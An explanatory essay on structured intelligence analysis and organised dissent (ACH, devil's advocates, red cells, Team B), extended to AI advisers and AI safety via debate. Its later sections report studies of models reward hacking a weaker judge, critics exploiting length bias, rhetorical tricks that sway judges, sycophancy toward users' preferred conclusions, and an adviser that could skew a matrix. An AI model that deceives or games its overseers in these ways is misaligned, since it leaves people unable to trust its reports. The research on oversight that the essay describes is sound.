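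Two experiments published in 2024 examined the layout of the matrix and the bias that ACH is meant to correct. In the first, 161 university staff and students judged pairs of hypotheses from 12 items of evidence. Most people chose the hypothesis with more evidence both for and against it when the hypotheses ran across the top, as Heuer recommends, or when the evidence came as plain text. Most chose the hypothesis with less of both when the hypotheses ran down the side. Listing hypotheses down the side may therefore help reduce the bias, though nobody has repeated the result.

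The second experiment involved 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15% relied on contrary evidence alone, as ACH recommends. The researchers then changed the credibility of some items so that a different answer became the better one. Almost everyone who weighed both sides noticed the change, but only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence alone did. That last group had only nine people. The tasks also came with the consistency marks filled in, and no participant had spent years believing one of the hypotheses. In their real work, analysts can be much more attached to a hypothesis, like those who explained away the wall in Curveball's case.

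Some earlier assessments were more favourable. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Robert Folker, an air force sergeant, concluded from an experiment in 2000 that analysis would benefit from more structure. A 2017 evaluation of 12 core techniques called ACH effective, but critics replied that the studies behind this conclusion were small and some had no proper control group. A later review of six experiments found little or no overall benefit and possible harm, and advised agencies not to make ACH compulsory. One of the review's two authors had helped to run several of the experiments, but the trials themselves support the finding of little or no overall benefit.

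### Did the trials test the right thing?

Heuer promised other benefits besides accuracy. The matrix records how an analyst reached a conclusion, and it lets colleagues who disagree find the exact cell they disagree about. It also makes analysts spend time on explanations they would otherwise have neglected. He did not want them to accept the totals automatically, writing that "You, not the matrix, must make the decision."

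The experiments tested few of these benefits. Researchers gave participants a complete list of hypotheses, so they did not test the first step, listing the hypotheses, which might have helped most with India. Participants worked alone, and nobody reviewed their reasoning months later. The matrix might help a team that has argued about one estimate for a year in ways that it doesn't help a volunteer filling in a questionnaire.

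The reply has limits, because Heuer also claimed that ACH "increases the odds of getting the right answer". The researchers who ran the British trial see no reason why a method that fails on tidy problems should succeed on messy ones. Their argument is fair about combining evidence, which is harder in real life, but it does not apply to thinking of new hypotheses, which the tidy problems left out.

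Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) examined finished intelligence instead in a pilot study for the research organisation RAND, reported in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. Publications that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than others, although some did not make their key assumptions or logic clear. This supports the techniques' defenders, but a publication can cover more outcomes without judging them correctly. Artner and colleagues also found that American agencies did not systematically evaluate the techniques, and called for controlled experiments under realistic conditions.

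Other critics think procedure matters less than knowledge. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* objects that generic methods do not help an analyst interpret a report, because she needs to know how the foreign government works and how the report reached her desk. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's own journal, argues that Heuer wrongly reduced analysis to psychology, when its purpose is to produce knowledge. In the technician's case, an analyst who knows nothing about missile radar cannot fill in the third row, however carefully she follows the steps.

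### Correcting and averaging the answers

Agencies can also improve judgments after analysts have made them. The researchers who reported the British trial's accuracy figures tried two ways to do this, and both need only arithmetic.

The first correction made each analyst's probabilities coherent, meaning consistent with the rules of probability. If an analyst gives four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%. Subtracting five points from each gives the closest set of figures that adds up to 100%, which is 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Across all 50 analysts, this correction cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each figure by the total instead cut it slightly further, to 0.13.

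The second was to average the corrected answers of several analysts. With all 50, the error fell to 0.09, 61% below where it started. Most of the gain came from the first three analysts, so an agency would not need a large panel. Giving more weight to analysts whose original figures were more coherent did not help.

These gains are less impressive than they look. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an error of about 0.14, so correction alone made the analysts only about as accurate as someone who knew nothing. Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because averages of random numbers move towards the middle. Larger groups of analysts did rank the tribes more accurately, while larger groups of random answers did not, which is better evidence for averaging.

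An agency can also use its past forecasts to correct new ones, but only if it has recorded them and checked how they turned out. Earlier research found that analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious, and that moving them closer to 0% or 100% made them more accurate.

Agencies can correct and average an AI system's forecasts in the same way, though neither step removes a mistake the system makes every time.

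### When the adviser fills in the matrix

An analyst using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) must be able to list the right hypotheses and judge what each item of evidence implies. Britain's wartime rocket expert could do neither for the V-2. His hypotheses did not include a liquid-fuel rocket, and he would have marked the size of the object on the test stand as strongly inconsistent with any rocket. He would have entered the same errors in an ACH matrix, so the method would not have corrected them.

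A superhuman adviser could supply both the missing hypothesis and the right marks. But if one AI system lists the hypotheses, picks the evidence and fills in every cell, the matrix is only a longer version of its answer. In the technician's case, an adviser who wanted "truthful" to win could get that result by changing just one of the 15 marks, the radar mark, from −2 to 0.

Some of the method still helps. People can accept a hypothesis from an adviser they do not trust, because listing it does not commit them to believing it. The greater danger is that the adviser will leave hypotheses out, so they should ask other sources for hypotheses and add the unwelcome ones themselves, including that the adviser is mistaken or lying. Heuer's advice to keep deception on the list until a systematic search has found no sign of it also applies here.

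The matrix also breaks one large judgment into smaller ones, some of which people may be able to make. The minister's staff cannot tell whether the rival will back down in the strait. But if the AI marks a fuel shortage as evidence against "the rival will fight", a naval officer can point out that a fleet short of fuel might attack early, before it runs out. The staff can also remove one item of evidence at a time, without the AI's help, to see which facts the forecast depends on, and then check those facts against other sources. Where a mark rests on reasoning that no human can follow, they still have to trust the adviser.

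Several projects have already used AI systems to carry out ACH. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, a set of online notes, reports that a practitioner, Scott Roberts, could not get a language model to do it in a single request. He had to ask for the hypotheses first and then ask about each one separately. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a matrix an AI produces from a single request deserves little confidence.

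*AgentCDM* (2025) describes language models trained to combine the answers of several other models using a procedure based on ACH. On a hard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, this raised the scores of two small models by 22.5 and 29.3 percentage points compared with using a single model. The trained system also beat voting and models that were only given the ACH steps as instructions, so the training itself helped. But multiple-choice questions already list the hypotheses, and nobody could train a system this way on questions like the minister's, which have no known answers.

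Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, apply the idea to forecasting from the news. A language model writes a list of warning signs that would distinguish the hypotheses, rates how strongly each sign points to each hypothesis, and then rates how clearly each news article shows each sign. The score of hypothesis h is

Σ d(j) × A(i, j) × I(j, h), added up over all articles i and signs j,

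where A is how clearly the article shows the sign and I is how strongly the sign points to the hypothesis. The weight d is the variance of a sign's ratings across the hypotheses. A sign that points equally to all of them has a variance of zero and drops out, like the first row of the technician's matrix. Unlike Heuer, the designers count support as well as contradiction.

The researchers have not yet reported full results, but their planned test is sensible. About 83% of the questions in one of their yes-or-no sets resolve as "no", so a program that always answered "no" would look accurate. They will therefore report separately on cases where the outcome was not what people expected. Even with a good result, the user would still depend on one model for both sets of ratings.

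A more capable model may not be better at resisting pressure from its user. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on data analysis and found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed when pushed towards a particular conclusion. If an analyst tells such a model which hypothesis she prefers, it may produce a matrix that favours that hypothesis. Her colleagues can test for flattery as the minister's staff would, but compare the matrices cell by cell. If the mark for the fuel shortage changes with the user's opinion, they should disregard that mark and ask a naval officer.

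## Red cells, devil's advocates and AI debate

An analyst who works through a structured technique alone has to think of the objections to her own view. Since the 1970s, intelligence services have tried several ways of giving that job to someone else, with mixed results. AI researchers are now testing a version in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do.

### Three ways to organise disagreement

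A devil's advocate argues against the accepted view, whether or not he believes his own objections. A rival team takes the same evidence as the first team and reaches its own answer. A red cell thinks as the adversary would, or explores possibilities that everyone else considers unlikely.

Suppose the minister's analysts expect the rival to back down in the strait. A devil's advocate would attack their reasons, a competing team would make its own forecast, and a red cell might write the rival admiral's plan for winning.

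| | Devil's advocate | Rival team | Red cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Usually the head of the agency whose view it attacks | The agency's head, sometimes with outsiders | The agency's head |
| What it sees | The draft judgment and the evidence behind it | The evidence the first team used | Intelligence on the subject, with no need for a draft to respond to |
| Who must answer it | The authors of the draft | The first team | Usually nobody |

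American agencies also failed to foresee the 1973 attack on Israel. William Colby, the CIA's director, wanted an automatic challenge to whatever his analysts agreed on, and a memorandum that December read, "Everyone wants a challenge mechanism." *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes what became of the idea.

Colby's staff interviewed current and former managers, most of whom opposed a permanent office. Some said a person playing a role takes increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows he is acting. One asked what policymakers could do with an objection that the agency had no reason to think correct. George Carver, who oversaw the national estimates, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but it is rash to assume they always are. The staff also noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least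 likely to have any effect.

In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed, as a compromise, that the agencies appoint a devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious harm if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby made a decision.

### Team B

The president's board of outside intelligence advisers thought a rival team should examine Soviet strategic weapons. Colby put the board off in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Bush and a committee of the board chose the members of three "B teams". One studied Soviet air defences, another missile accuracy, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims.

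The teams studying air defences and missile accuracy worked quietly and constructively. Pipes's team produced what Marchio calls a lengthy polemic meant to discredit the CIA's analysts, and someone soon leaked it. Richards Heuer later wrote that the name Team B reminded him of "predictable failure and entrenched warfare".

Pipes's team also reasoned much as American analysts later did about Iraq's missing trucks. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one. The Soviet threat turned out to be smaller than the team had argued.

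The choice of question probably helps explain why the teams fared so differently. Two groups that disagree about a missile's accuracy can compare their calculations and find the assumption that divides them. A question about a government's ultimate aims leaves much more room for people's prior opinions. And if officials choose a rival team because they already know what its members think, they learn little from its disagreement.

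### The CIA's Red Cell

George Tenet, the CIA's director, ordered the creation of a red cell within two days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration*, it was a small group, mainly of analysts, that focused at first on terrorist threats. Tenet wanted it to think unconventionally and write thought-provoking memos that didn't claim to be authoritative.

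That freedom makes the Red Cell's work hard to score. A memorandum about an unlikely attack is not wrong just because the attack never happens, and it may have helped if it led someone to close a security gap. But having a red cell did not protect the CIA from a bad consensus. The group had existed for about a year when the agencies issued their October 2002 estimate on Iraq, which relied on Curveball. Congress responded in 2004 by telling the new director of national intelligence to have "red-team" analysis done on intelligence products themselves.

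### Israel's devil's advocates before 7 October 2023

After the 1973 war, Israel set up a devil's-advocate office whose head reports directly to the chief of military intelligence. The office was still operating when Hamas, which ruled Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people.

The head of the unit had warned four times in the previous three weeks that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a story broken by Israel's Channel 12 and covered in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. In late September he wrote twice to all senior decision-makers in the army and political leadership. He argued that Hamas's view of the world had changed, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*. His unit had by then shrunk to a handful of people.

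He was not alone. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, counts two documents from military intelligence and two from Shin Bet, the domestic security service, that warned of a growing danger of war. Another was due to go out on 8 October.

The Israeli military published the findings of its own review in February 2025 (Roll, 2025, *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*). The Jerusalem Post reported that Hamas had come close to a mass invasion three times between April 2022 and April 2023. Military intelligence learned of this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners. Its officers said the main failure was that nobody at any level of the army, Shin Bet or the government had considered that Hamas might try a mass invasion.

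This suggests that even a successful devil's advocate might not have prepared ministers for the attack that came. A "confrontation" with Hamas could have meant rocket fire or a clash at the fence, so a minister might have believed the warnings and still prepared for the wrong attack. Arguing that Hamas was not deterred does not establish what it would do. A red cell told to play Hamas and plan an attack would have had a better chance of thinking of a mass invasion.

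*Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) attributes part of the failure to civilian leaders, whose worldviews and political priorities affect whether they question, discount or ignore a warning. Even a devil's advocate who is free to write to everyone may have no way to make them reply.

### Does it matter whether the dissenter means it?

Laboratory experiments provide some support for using devil's advocates. Charles Schwenk reviewed these experiments in 1990 and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised a plan than when they had only an expert's recommendation.

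Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced more and better solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when one was assigned to play devil's advocate. This was true even when the devil's advocate was known to hold the view he was arguing for. The finding fits the complaint of Colby's managers that role-playing is artificial. However, the experiment measured the ideas people produced, and a group can have better ideas without reaching the right conclusion.

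The mere fact that an analyst sincerely objects to a judgment is also evidence that the judgment is wrong. Suppose one in five of an agency's judgments is wrong, and one analyst objects to 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Her objection is six times as likely when the judgment is wrong, so it raises the chance of an error from 20% to 60%. If a devil's advocate must object to every paper, his objecting leaves that chance at 20%, and readers can learn only from the content of his objections.

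But the sincere analyst says nothing about 40% of the errors, and in an agency that punishes dissent she may say nothing about any of them. A devil's advocate at least makes sure that someone states the case against every judgment. The drawback is that readers may discount his warnings because they know that disagreeing is his job. This probably happened to the head of the Israeli unit, though he seems to have meant his warnings.

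### When the challenger knows less than the adviser

Members of a rival team know roughly as much as the people they challenge, but a human challenging a superhuman adviser would be in the position of Britain's wartime rocket expert.

Richard Shryock, who led the CIA's inquiry into its own failure in 1973, thought a challenger's value came more from a different perspective than from knowledge. He wanted someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read every piece of current intelligence. A person with no special knowledge can still question an AI system's assumptions, but may not be able to tell a good reply from a bad one.

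*Confirmation bias* (2025), which presents two studies of people supervising an AI, stresses how hard it is to usefully help judges who know that the system is usually right. The obvious alternative is to have another AI challenge the system, but models often make the same errors.

### How AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. In its basic form, it has four steps:

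1. The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, poses a question with two possible answers.
2. Two AI systems, often copies of the same model, each take one answer to defend.
3. They present their cases and respond to each other over several rounds.
4. The judge decides which answer is right.

Developers can also use debate for training, by rewarding the system that wins.

The case for debate depends on the claim that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. A liar has to keep his whole story consistent, while his opponent needs to find only one false statement.

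Suppose one system says that 1,024 delivery receipts add up to 60,000 tonnes of fuel for the rival's navy, when the true total is 90,000. The judge has no time to add them up. The opponent asks the first system for a separate total for each half of the pile. At least one of these must be false if they add up to 60,000, so the opponent picks a false one and asks the first system to divide that half in the same way. After ten divisions only one receipt is in dispute, and the judge can read it.

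The opponent wins because he knows at every stage which half is false. A dishonest debater can try to prevent this by making an argument so tangled that an honest opponent cannot find the error. In *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a form of debate to counter this, in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true.

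Whether the honest debater wins also depends on what persuades the judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. If a false answer would persuade the judge more than the true one, better debaters will make the result worse. Debaters also cannot expose a false belief that they both hold.

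### Early experiments

In most of the early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, much as a source has access that an analyst lacks. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser. But the researchers had the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Few real advisers are wrong that often, so the comparison overstates the advantage of debate.

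In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. But the debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A minister who hears two systems argue about a foreign leader's intentions has no such text to check their claims against.

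Later in 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on tasks without a hidden text, where the debaters' only advantage was that they were stronger models than the judge. Debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several newer experiments involve people who start with mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

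Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people and several AI judges. The questions concerned unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two answers. The results for judges who worked alone were:

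| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Could the change be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Unlikely |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Unlikely |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72% | 48% | Unlikely |

The human result is encouraging but modest. By design, about half the participants held a false general belief about the topic, and the group started at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had merely confused people into guessing, their score would have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the actual gain. They would also have done much better by asking GPT-5.2 and believing its answers. That would be bad advice if they had reason to think GPT-5.2 was lying, which is the case debate is meant for, but the comparison shows how much the human judges could still improve.

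Judges were right somewhat more often when they were more confident. In a larger group that included people who would later discuss the question together, 61% were right after reading the debate. Among those who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right, but only 28% of the judgments were made with that much confidence.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels. When they combined people's separate votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62%. Panels of copies of one AI model did worse when they had to reach a consensus, and copies in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. An organisation that uses a panel should therefore collect separate votes before anyone talks.

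Style can sway judges even when the evidence stays the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure reflects what a manipulative debater could gain rather than what a typical one does.

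Only 30% of the participants who could have spotted the manipulating side did so, and those who did were less likely to side with it. People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may be because attending to physical evidence improves people's judgment, or because better judges are more likely to attend to it.

Participants were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, so the difference may be because those two were easier.

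### Training systems to debate

Judges' mistakes matter more in training than in a single debate. A model rewarded for convincing a judge will repeat whatever works, including exploiting the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent can prevent reward hacking. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematical problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model also played a critic that attacked the solution and earned a reward when the judge rejected it. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could see when the judge was fooled, but they kept those answers out of the training.

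Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The steadier accuracy matters more than the two-point higher peak, because developers who do not know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

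In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting the attacks to 150 words or fewer solved this, though Kenton and colleagues point out that a short limit can also stop a critic from explaining a real flaw. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. In a similar experiment by L. Wells and colleagues, also in 2026, solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

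Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also cite Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but in all four games the overseer succeeded less often as the other system became stronger.

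### AI as a persuader

AI systems are now better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations, mostly about political issues in Britain. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them for an average of eight hours. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In a separate test, an AI system raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers.

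The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They averaged 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims, and its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. The effects faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a minister deciding whether to send ships would act long before that.

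Debate researchers gave an answer to this before the experiment took place. The AI systems in these conversations faced no opponent, whereas in a debate an equally persuasive opponent can point out the falsehoods. Khan and colleagues tested this by having each debater write 16 versions of an argument and submit the one most likely to persuade. As the debaters became more persuasive, the judges became more accurate.

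This is a good answer as long as the sides are evenly matched and the judge can check something. Khan's judges had genuine quotations to rely on, but Liu's participants had only the debaters' accounts of the story, and a trick by one side was enough to sway them. Kenton's critic could win on length alone. Word limits fixed this, and a similar limit removed the AI's lead in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that short speeches are a sensible precaution in any debate before a human judge.

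### A debate about the strait

Suppose the minister has two copies of an AI system debate whether the rival will back down. One argues that the rival will, because its fleet is short of fuel, and cites an intercepted call in which an admiral complains about the shortage. The other replies that a tanker arrived the day after the call. The minister's staff check satellite photographs of the port and find the tanker. They have settled one point without trusting either debater, and without the debate they might never have thought to look for a tanker.

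The first system then argues that the rival's president needs a foreign loan and cannot afford a fight. The second says the president has promised his voters that he will never give way. The staff can confirm both facts, but no photograph shows which matters more to him. The minister now knows that the forecast depends on this question, but she still has to guess the answer.

She should give the verdict only as much weight as the accuracy of judges in past experiments justifies. Suppose she initially thinks the rival has a 10% chance of backing down, and her staff then decide that the system predicting this has won the debate. If they are right as often as the human judges in the supersonic-flight experiment, 58% of the time, her estimate should rise only to 13%. If they are as accurate as Khan's judges, at 88%, it should rise to 45%. The lower figure is probably nearer the truth, because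 her question has no hidden text against which quotations can be checked, as Khan's experiment did.

Her staff can rerun the debate with the speaking order reversed, and once more with each copy defending the other's answer. If the first speaker wins every time, they should ignore the verdict and keep the photograph of the tanker.
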